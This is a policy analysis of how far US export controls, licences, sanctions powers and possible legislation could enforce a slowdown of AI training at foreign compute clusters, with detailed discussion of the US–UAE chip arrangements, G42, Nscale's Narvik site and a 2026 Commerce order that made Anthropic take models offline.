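The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a wilful violation to be punished with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. If an owner illegally transferred chips worth $105 million, the amount Nscale borrowed for its chips at Glomfjord, the maximum civil fine would be $210 million.

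US authorities can collect such fines more easily from a company with American assets, such as Nscale. A state-owned company with little business in the United States might not pay.

BIS can also cut a company off from future supplies by issuing a denial order, which bars the company from taking part in transactions involving US goods, or by putting it on the Entity List. Nvidia could then refuse to deliver new chips. Because the EAR also cover software and technology, the company might lose some updates and technical help for the chips it already has.

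The effect would depend on how much of the cluster was finished. Nscale has few of its contracted chips running so far, so it would be unable to deliver most of the capacity it had sold, including at its US sites. An owner with a finished cluster would be affected only as parts failed and competitors moved to newer models, which could easily be too late for a slowdown meant to last six months.

Cutting off supply could even remove a reason to cooperate. An owner that still expects new chips risks losing them if it disobeys, but once BIS has put it on the Entity List, it may decide to get as much use as possible from the chips it has.

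Washington can also put pressure on the host government. In the November rule, BIS listed measures it might take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system. These threats concern access for Chinese companies, but the US government could make similar ones over a slowdown. Such threats would probably work better on a country still waiting for most of its chips.

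### Chip controls in the annual defence bill

Congress may soon add to these rules. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding tougher restrictions on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

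The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The act would do little to change what the owner of a cluster in Norway or Britain may do with its chips.

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers have also been negotiating as part of the defence bill, could affect allied countries more. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism, such as a location check or periodic on-site audits, on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer to or within any foreign country. Owners in Norway and Britain could then have a continuing duty even though they needed no licence.

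The mechanism would be meant to detect illegal diversion to countries of concern. An audit could confirm that the chips were still in Narvik, but the Act would not limit what Microsoft or a later tenant trained on them. Rehman also objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to move chips or hide evidence. If Congress passed the Act this month and the Commerce Department used the full year, the requirement would begin in December 2027. Most of Narvik's Rubin chips might arrive before then, and the Act as quoted would cover them only if they were later transferred or put to a different use.

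## The US–UAE chip agreement and its safeguards

Between 2024 and 2026, Washington moved from private contracts and licences with many conditions to a public rule with very few. The largest buyers in the UAE no longer need a chip licence, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still write a training limit into the next licence for Saudi Arabia. Only the two most recent of the six main texts are public in full.

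| Text | Whom it binds | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | The companies' descriptions |
| AI cooperation framework, May 2025 | The US and UAE governments, but it is unclear how firmly | Official statements and press reports |
| Microsoft's licences, up to November 2025 | Microsoft | Quantities and a few conditions |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The two companies and their suppliers | Quantities and a general description of the conditions |
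| UAE export rule, July 2026 | Anyone who sends advanced chips to the UAE or transfers them there | Full text |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Nobody, legally | Full text |

### The 2024 assurances between Microsoft and G42

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement came with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. Much of Washington's concern at the time was about China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a think-tank study based on a visit in late 2024, describes the UAE as a test case for working with countries that want good relations with both the United States and China.

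Microsoft and G42 do not appear to have released the full text of their agreement. This makes it hard to tell how long their promises on security and customer checks last, whether they cover chips that G42 gets from other suppliers, or what Microsoft may do if G42 breaks them.

Neither government is a party to the agreement between Microsoft and G42. If G42 let in a forbidden customer, Microsoft could sue, stop supplying its software or do nothing. BIS could punish G42 only if the act also broke a licence or an export rule. But a private contract does not depend on export law, so the July 2026 rule may not have changed Microsoft's rights.

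### The May 2025 framework and its reported quota

The US and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Neither government seems to have published the full text. Press reports say the agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies operating in the country.

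If all the chips were GB300s, at about 2.5 H100s each, the quota would work out as follows:

- The whole quota is 500,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, or 85% of Colossus 2.
- G42's share is 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost exactly what Epoch expects in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

The four-to-one split was probably a more important safeguard than the total, because it would have left most of the country's advanced chips with companies that have to obey US orders. But a quota only limits how many chips arrive, so G42 could train any model it liked with its 100,000 chips unless a licence forbade it.

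The UAE has also reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). These investments give the UAE more to lose in a dispute, but they do nothing to secure the chips in Abu Dhabi.

### The first licences and the November 2025 approvals

Under the framework, BIS still had to approve each shipment, and it started with US companies such as Microsoft. G42 objected to being left out. Its spokesperson argued in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025) that the company had the protocols both to house the most advanced chips safely and to own them.

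In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the same number it authorised for Humain. That is roughly a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs, and about a third of G42's reported annual quota.

According to Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the approvals were delayed in part because the Commerce Department reportedly withheld them until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges, and because members of Congress were worried about the country's relationship with China. The approvals also came after Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, bought a stake worth about $500 million in a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, a US envoy. The timing has made the chip sales a partisan issue in Washington,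 though it does not show that the purchase influenced the decision.

The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approvals without publishing them. In *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a press release carried by AAP, G42 said its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of technical and compliance controls that it designed itself, would govern the chips. G42 added that the framework had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. A company's own description of its controls is weak evidence of how they work, and it is unclear whether US officials can test them.

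Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave some of the detail in testimony to a House committee in February 2026. The National (2026) reported that G42 had agreed to use cryptographic tracking and to verify its end users. The company would also build a "common operating picture" through which US policymakers could see whether anyone was gaining improper access to clusters that G42 owned and used.

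If the system works as Helberg described, it would be useful in a slowdown because US officials could learn without a tip-off that G42 had let in a new tenant, although the system would not let them remove that tenant. Helberg also called it a pilot for a voluntary model, so G42 may be free to leave.

G42 received its first batch of chips in May 2026, about six months after the approval. The size of the batch is not public. Just Security notes that no more chips had reached the company before the July rule. The strict version of the safeguards therefore applied to G42 for only about two months, and to at most 35,000 chips.

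### What the July 2026 rule allows

On 10 July, BIS removed the UAE from the country groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons and moved it into A:5, a group of close partners. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran.

Advanced chips need no licence for export to most countries in Country Group A:5. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of recipients. Some of these recipients can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to receive many other sensitive goods, including military items and security equipment.

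| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | – |
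| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No | No | – |

Core42 is G42's cloud computing company. Anthropic and CoreWeave are not on the list, so either would need approval to receive its own chips in the UAE, though Anthropic could still rent chips from Microsoft or Amazon. Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, is not on the list either. BIS extended its approval of the US companies to all their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42, so shipments may have to go to G42 itself.

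The exemption applies only when "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the chips. Who counts as an end user is less obvious. If tenants counted, G42 could rent only to other listed organisations, and BIS would have a say over every replacement tenant.

That reading is probably wrong. BIS does not normally treat renting out computing power as an export, and in November it wrote a special rule to reach Chinese tenants. It probably would not have needed that rule if every tenant were already an end user. A customer that rents whole servers and holds all the passwords is a harder case, and BIS might try to treat it differently.

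Under the Federal Register text, a purchaser or intermediate consignee can take part in a licence-free transaction without being on the list of approved companies. A finance company could therefore pay for chips that go to Oracle. G42 could perhaps do the same after its approval lapsed, as long as Oracle received the chips and only listed companies used them. If so, Stargate UAE could keep growing after April 2027 even if BIS refused to renew G42's approval, but only with a US company in charge of the chips.

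The rule sets no quota, so it does not enforce the 500,000 total or the four-to-one split. BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework, and the two governments may still be observing the numbers informally. Approval is also not tied to a particular building. BIS left G42's address blank and noted that an approved company may take delivery at any of its addresses in the UAE. Under the older Validated End User programme, BIS vetted the data centre first.

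For chips, the rule also has no security standard, no duty to report tenants and no right of inspection. It may have ended some duties that BIS had already imposed. A general provision of the EAR releases companies from a licence's conditions once the same goods could be shipped without one. If that provision applies here, G42 no longer has to meet the conditions on its May delivery, and Microsoft no longer has to meet those on its earlier licences. The US government may have made separate, non-public arrangements with either company.

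### What "become U.S. companies" could mean

G42 and Core42 have 270 days of licence-free access, from 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027. BIS explained in the introduction to the rule that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. The law firm Covington summarises the deadline the same way.

The binding text, however, does not mention becoming a US company. Under it, the approval expires on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Read literally, this leaves the decision to BIS, which could let the approval lapse even if G42 became American, or preserve it by giving notice even if G42 stayed Emirati.

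BIS did not define the phrase, and the possible meanings would have very different effects on a cluster in Abu Dhabi:

- **Incorporation.** G42 could set up a parent company in Delaware within days, and Sheikh Tahnoun could own all of its shares. A US order would formally bind the parent, but the same people would run the company.
- **Headquarters.** BIS uses "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight American companies. If G42's senior managers moved to the United States, US courts could reach them personally.
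- **Majority ownership.** US investors would hold more than half of the company. This would matter most if their shares carried votes. Nvidia's non-voting shares in Nscale show that ownership and votes can be separate.

Emirati officials seem to have majority US ownership of G42 in mind. Just Security cites a reported promise that G42 would become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an Emirati newspaper article that relays a Wall Street Journal report, says only that G42 is considering selling some of its shares to American investors, which could mean much less than half. It is unclear how far the talks have got.

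A real change of control at G42 would matter a great deal in a slowdown. At present the US government has to work around G42 by giving orders to Oracle and OpenAI and hoping that only they have administrative access. If American investors controlled G42, the US government could also give orders to G42 itself, which is the builder and probably owns the chips. The situation would then be much closer to CoreWeave's in southern Norway. The Emirati government could no longer exert influence through ordinary company decisions and would have to use its legal powers or force.

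A sale of G42 in name only would change much less. Abu Dhabi could keep the right to appoint the chief executive, or move the UAE data centres into a separate company before selling the rest. The buyers might also be investment funds with large interests elsewhere in the Gulf, which would probably be reluctant to confront the Emirati government. If G42 became American, it might also have to pay the tax that Trump has threatened to put on US companies that build data centres overseas.

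If G42 misses the deadline, it could be back on the list about five weeks after applying to BIS for approval, or have no gap if it applied in February. Any company in the UAE can apply. The commerce secretary has to decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant.

Until April, the deadline gives BIS some influence over G42, which has a good reason to continue its voluntary tracking and avoid unsuitable tenants. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can. Expiry would stop new licence-free shipments, but G42 would keep the chips it already had.

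### The dispute over whether Washington gave up control

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the Trump administration gave away a valuable asset, "control over compute", and got little for it. They found no new security commitments from the UAE. In their view, state-backed companies such as G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. They also expect model weights to be harder to protect from theft, because US officials have less visibility and less legal authority.

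Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, took the opposite view and called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He had already said at the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's event *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* that what mattered was a "verified" and trusted control regime combining export controls with cybersecurity, physical security and practical compliance.

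This argument has some merit, because G42 wants American chips, customers and investors for many years and could lose all three in a scandal over Chinese access. But the July rule does not require the verification that Al Kaissi described. A company's own checks on its tenants, which it is free to stop, are a much weaker safeguard than a reporting requirement backed by the loss of its licence.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the rule removed limits on remote access by Chinese companies, because those limits had been licence conditions. This criticism was largely right in July, but later events have made it partly out of date. Covington explains that the rule kept BIS's existing controls on Chinese-owned recipients and on training AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Those controls did not cover ordinary commercial renting of computing power.

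The November rule on remote access closed much of that gap. G42 now needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with more computing power than about 758 H100s, whether or not G42 is an approved entity. But BIS would have to detect violations without regular reports from G42. Its export control officer in the UAE could ask questions and visit sites, but would find it hard to tell from outside who was logged in.

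The table compares what Washington could do about a G42 cluster under the November 2025 approval with what it can do now.

| Aim | Under the November 2025 approval | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of chips | Yes, to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | No limit in the rule |
| Learn who uses them | Reporting requirements | Voluntary tracking, unless unpublished terms remain |
| Keep out large Chinese tenants | Probably, through licence conditions | Yes, through the November rule |
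| Keep out a French or Emirati tenant | Possibly, through licence conditions | No |
| Stop future deliveries | Refuse the next licence | Take G42 off the list or let its approval expire |
| Limit the size of training runs | Write the limit into the next licence | Write a new rule |

The US government has kept the power to withhold new chips, and it can use that power quickly because it can change the list without consulting the public. It gave up mainly the chance to set terms for chips after delivery. This loss matters for a slowdown, but less than it appears to, because none of the known licence terms limited training.

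The loss matters more for some recipients than for others. Microsoft and Oracle are US companies, so the US government has other ways to give them orders. G42's approval expires in April unless BIS extends it. UAE government agencies have an approval with no end date, and the US government cannot give them orders as it can US companies. The criticism is therefore strongest for the agencies, although most of the public argument has been about G42.

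Humain got approval to buy the same number of chips as G42 in the same month. Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, is still subject to licensing, so Humain's security and reporting duties should still apply. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the UAE's terms. If they get them, BIS will lose those conditions there too.

The rule could also be reversed. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted closer scrutiny if control of Congress changed, and the Democrats have since won both houses. Congress could hold hearings or legislate, and a later administration could restore licensing as quickly as this one dropped it. But any new licence would apply only to new chips, and G42 might already have several hundred thousand by then.

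### The San Francisco Declaration

The UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration, on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, with the United States and eight other governments on 15 November 2026. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, India and Qatar among the signatories. Norway, Portugal and Saudi Arabia did not sign. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025.

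According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the governments agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and computing systems. AI chips and the clusters built from them seem to qualify for protection. The governments also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

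The declaration is not legally binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation, with no trade bans or treaty obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says the governments left open how they would carry out and pay for their commitments. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics call the initiative as a whole non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

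The working group on security may be the most useful part for a slowdown. Officials from the UAE, Britain and the United States will meet regularly about protecting AI infrastructure, and they could also discuss what to do with idle clusters. The published agenda doesn't include this so far. The governments want to speed up the use of AI, and two of the groups are about innovation policy and adoption.

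A host government might even cite the declaration in its favour. The signatories called for stronger national policies to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control". If a US company tried to shut down a cluster that ran Emirati government services, the UAE could argue that the shutdown was the kind of outside control it had promised to prevent.

### What the UAE government could do with its own chips

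US export law now places few limits on how UAE government agencies acquire and use advanced chips. A ministry can import any number of them without a licence. It can train a model of any size, for civilian or military purposes, because the approval expressly covers the defence ministry and the armed forces. BIS also dropped its restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes, though the limits on weapons of mass destruction still apply.

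If US labs paused training, an Emirati agency with enough chips could therefore lawfully continue training. It could also rent computing power to a lab from a country outside the slowdown, such as France, since the tenant would not normally need a licence.

| What a UAE agency might do with its chips | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | No |
| Pass the chips to the armed forces | No |
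| Pass them to G42 | No until 6 April 2027, then yes unless BIS renews the approval |
| Pass them to another state-owned company | Yes, unless BIS has approved it |
| Rent 5,000 H100s to a French lab | Probably not |
| Rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, unless exempt |
| Ship them to Saudi Arabia or China | Yes |

The most practical limit is that BIS did not extend the agencies' approval to their contractors or to state-owned companies, and few ministries could run a large training cluster with their own staff. If an agency handed the machines to an unlisted local contractor, the transfer might need a licence, because the contractor could count as a consignee or an end user. The agency could use G42 until April, or a listed US company at any time, but a US company might have to refuse during a slowdown.

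It is unclear whether any agency has bought such chips directly. The chips in the UAE with known owners belong to companies. Agencies could take over some of these chips faster than they could order and install their own. A transfer from G42 or Microsoft to a ministry would not need a US export licence, but if the owner refused to hand over the chips, the ministry would need a legal basis in the UAE to take them.

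## How far a US slowdown would bind companies' sites abroad

A UAE ministry with its own chips could keep training no matter what the US labs decided. At clusters that US companies run or rent, the effect depends on the kind of slowdown. One lab can delay its own training, several labs can agree to slow down together, Congress can regulate training, or the president can order US companies to stop training worldwide.

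### One lab delays its own training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security or safety incident prompted the decision.

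The delay covers one stage of one company's next model. Anthropic's smaller research runs continue, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the chips would go to later training stages of models that had already finished pretraining. The decision also doesn't bind anyone else, so the companies that own Anthropic's buildings and chips can keep expanding, and other tenants can train what they like.

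Anthropic is not the known user of Narvik, Sines, Stargate UAE or Waltham Cross, so its delay has probably changed nothing at the large foreign sites. For a lab that did the same at a rented site abroad, the main limit would be the rent. Microsoft's first Narvik contract, at $6.2 billion for five years, works out at about $24 million a week. Leaving that capacity idle would cost:

- about $143 million for six weeks
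- about $1.24 billion for a year.

Nscale would be very unlikely to find and install a new tenant in six weeks, and an exclusive lease would give it no right to try. After a year, the existing tenant would have a strong reason to sublet the space or negotiate an exit, as the change of tenant at Narvik suggests.

### Several labs agree to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published a first essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not define "slow".

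Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the labs broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have made them. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, so under their theory Anthropic's six-week delay is legal but would be illegal if the four labs had agreed to it together. The public endorsements may not amount to an agreement. Lawyers also disagree about how antitrust law should treat an actual agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such cooperation needs special protection.

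The government could reduce the antitrust risk. Amodei suggested in September that it mediate the labs' talks or at least enable them. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that federal officials sponsor. But Congress wrote it to help companies expand supplies for national defence, so it is poorly suited to a slowdown.

The government has not so far sponsored a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as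 pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown.

A real agreement would affect foreign clusters mainly by removing possible tenants. Microsoft took the space at Narvik when OpenAI did not. If both had signed such an agreement, Nscale would have had to offer the space to a European lab, a government or a company that wanted it for inference. Nscale would have had no duty to leave the chips idle unless it had also signed.

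The labs could promise not to take over capacity that another signatory had given up. That would close part of the gap, but Nscale's largest potential customers would be agreeing not to rent from it, which would give Nscale a strong reason to sue. European competition law could also apply, because it covers agreements that companies carry out in Europe, wherever they sign them.

An agreement might not need to last long enough for this to matter. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that this lead is rarely more than 6–12 months. A run that took three months on Colossus 2 would take about 17 months on the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, so an outsider who rented that phase on the first day of a slowdown could not finish before it ended. Epoch AI forecasts that the full 1,000 MW site will have eight times the first phase's computing power on five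 times the electrical power, so the same run would take about two months there. The gap at foreign sites is small today but could be serious by 2028.

### Congress regulates training

Amodei proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors with little human help), and pacing of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further by forcing a pause and banning the most advanced AI.

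Courts would presume that either law applied only inside the United States unless Congress had clearly said otherwise, a rule known as the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on employment discrimination did not protect a US citizen working in Saudi Arabia, even though the employer was a US company.

Congress changed the result within months. It extended the ban to US employers abroad and to foreign companies they control, judging control by shared management, ownership and operations. It also exempted employers where compliance would break the host country's law. If a law on AI training copied these rules, it would cover a Norwegian subsidiary of CoreWeave but probably not G42, in which Microsoft has a minority stake and one board seat. If it also copied the exemption, a host government could free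 a US-run cluster from the law by making compliance illegal.

If the law had no clause covering conduct abroad, the US government would have to argue that the regulated conduct happened in the United States. That argument is plausible when engineers in San Francisco start and supervise a run in Narvik, but much weaker when a London team operates the same cluster, even if the team works for a US company.

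A US law slowing AI training would need to say explicitly from the start that it covers companies' sites abroad, because resolving the question later could easily take longer than the slowdown. In a similar dispute, US investigators had a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft could retrieve them from the United States, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that the statute behind the warrant did not extend to data in Ireland. More than four years after the dispute began, and before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

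The wording would also have to specify who has the duty. A duty on developers would bind Microsoft as the tenant at Narvik, but Nscale could rent the space to someone else. A duty on data centre operators would bind CoreWeave in southern Norway but have little effect on Nscale's site in the north.

Congress could also regulate the finished models. The EU's AI Act covers models offered in the EU wherever they were trained, and a US law could similarly bar the sale in the US of models whose developers had exceeded a training limit. A French lab in Narvik would then risk losing its American customers, but the law would not deter a government training a model for its own army or ministries, because it would have no American customers to lose.

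### The president orders US companies to stop

The president has no general power to close a business. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. An order to stop AI training worldwide would also need authority from a statute, most likely the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions.

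Under IEEPA, the president first declares a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions and the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Both steps can happen on the same day.

A president who relied on IEEPA alone might be able to stop a US company's training in Norway more easily than in Texas, because the power depends on a foreign interest in the property involved. At Narvik, a British company owns the site and a Norwegian agency has lent money for it, so the foreign interest is obvious. When a US lab trains on its own chips in Texas, there may be no foreign interest at all.

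IEEPA also requires the threat to be foreign, so it fits poorly if the worry is that American models are dangerous in themselves. To invoke it, the administration would probably point to foreign spies stealing the models' weights or foreign users misusing them.

Courts have limited IEEPA before. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because IEEPA does not let the president regulate the exchange of "informational materials". A lab could argue that this exception covers its model's answers, or even its weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would also look closely at a novel order to stop training.

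The US government has already used IEEPA to write a rule with an AI training threshold. Under a 2023 executive order, the Treasury Department barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies, including those developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rule restricts investment, not training itself, but it also requires American investors to stop the foreign companies they control from making the same investments.

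### The limits on US persons in export law

Export law offers a second route. Most of it regulates goods and technology, but the Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS control what "US persons" do abroad, even if they handle no American goods. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

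This power applies only to listed purposes: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, certain foreign nuclear projects at sea, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Ordinary commercial training is not on the list. BIS could perhaps use the power to stop Americans from helping train a model for the Emirati armed forces, but it would need a new statute to stop them from helping a French lab.

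A rule that binds US persons can work fast when it applies. In October 2022 BIS restricted US persons' support for advanced chipmaking in China. Within days ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule for AI training would personally bind an American engineer at Nscale or G42, while British and Emirati colleagues could keep working. A cluster that depended on a few American engineers might have trouble running.

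### Subsidiaries and minority stakes

US companies usually run foreign sites through local subsidiaries. Unlike a branch, which is legally part of the US company, a subsidiary is a separate company under local law, and US sanctions usually do not cover it. The main exceptions are the sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Iran rules cover any foreign company that Americans control, including by holding at least half the shares or a majority of board seats.

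| Legal power | US company and its foreign branches | Foreign subsidiary it controls | Foreign company in which it has a minority stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA order | Yes | Only if the order says so | Usually not |
| US-person rules | Yes, for listed purposes | Only its American staff | Only its American staff |
| Controls on chips, software and technology | Yes | Yes, if it holds a controlled item | Yes, if it holds a controlled item |
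| New training law | Yes, if it covers conduct abroad | If Congress includes controlled companies | Unlikely |

The gap for subsidiaries is smaller in practice, because the US parent appoints the directors and usually holds the administrative accounts. An order to the parent could therefore stop the jobs without naming the subsidiary. Sanctions also commonly forbid Americans to approve or support a foreign company's transaction that they could not legally carry out themselves. A subsidiary that continued would have to do so without its parent's engineers, money or software.

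The same rule matters more where a US company holds only a minority stake. If a US order prohibited training, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who sits on G42's board, might have to withdraw from any board decision to continue it, but the other directors could still approve it. Nvidia's non-voting shares in Nscale would give the US government even less influence over that company.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

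The US government has already made a US lab switch off models worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on its recipient without public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models.

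A US order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's top-tier AI models arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (*Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). An order to one company in San Francisco thus took effect the same evening in other companies' data centres in many countries, with no host government involved.

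Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company called the order a "misunderstanding" and objected that it did not come from a transparent, fair process. The company then negotiated, and Commerce exempted some trusted partners on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, following a review that Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

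The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce relied partly on the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would get Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk does not easily justify cutting off a law firm in Canada. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters like the directive usually concern specific buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the directive broke with BIS's long-held position that remote access is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

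None of this prevented the cut-off. In a slowdown, too, a lab that depends on the government for much else may obey a doubtful order first and contest it later.

Commerce could send a similar letter about training, requiring a licence before a US lab sent model weights or training software to any cluster abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are an actual item of technology. The lab would then have difficulty starting or resuming a run in Narvik, but the letter would not restrict a European lab that trained its own model there with its own code.

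The June order also did not restrict the hardware. Anthropic and Amazon withdrew two models, but the chips that had run those models could be used for other work minutes later.

### Other cases in which Microsoft cut off a customer

The best-known European case is less clear. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the Treasury added the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

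Smith said in June 2025 that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A company spokesperson had earlier said that Microsoft was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account and the rest of the court kept its services, but neither establishes who decided to disconnect him. The court later chose a German open-source package to replace Microsoft's office software.

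In July 2025, without a US order, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara went to court in Delhi, complaining that it could not reach its own data, and Microsoft restored the services within days. So a host country's courts can put pressure on a US provider quickly, at least when the order comes from a third government.

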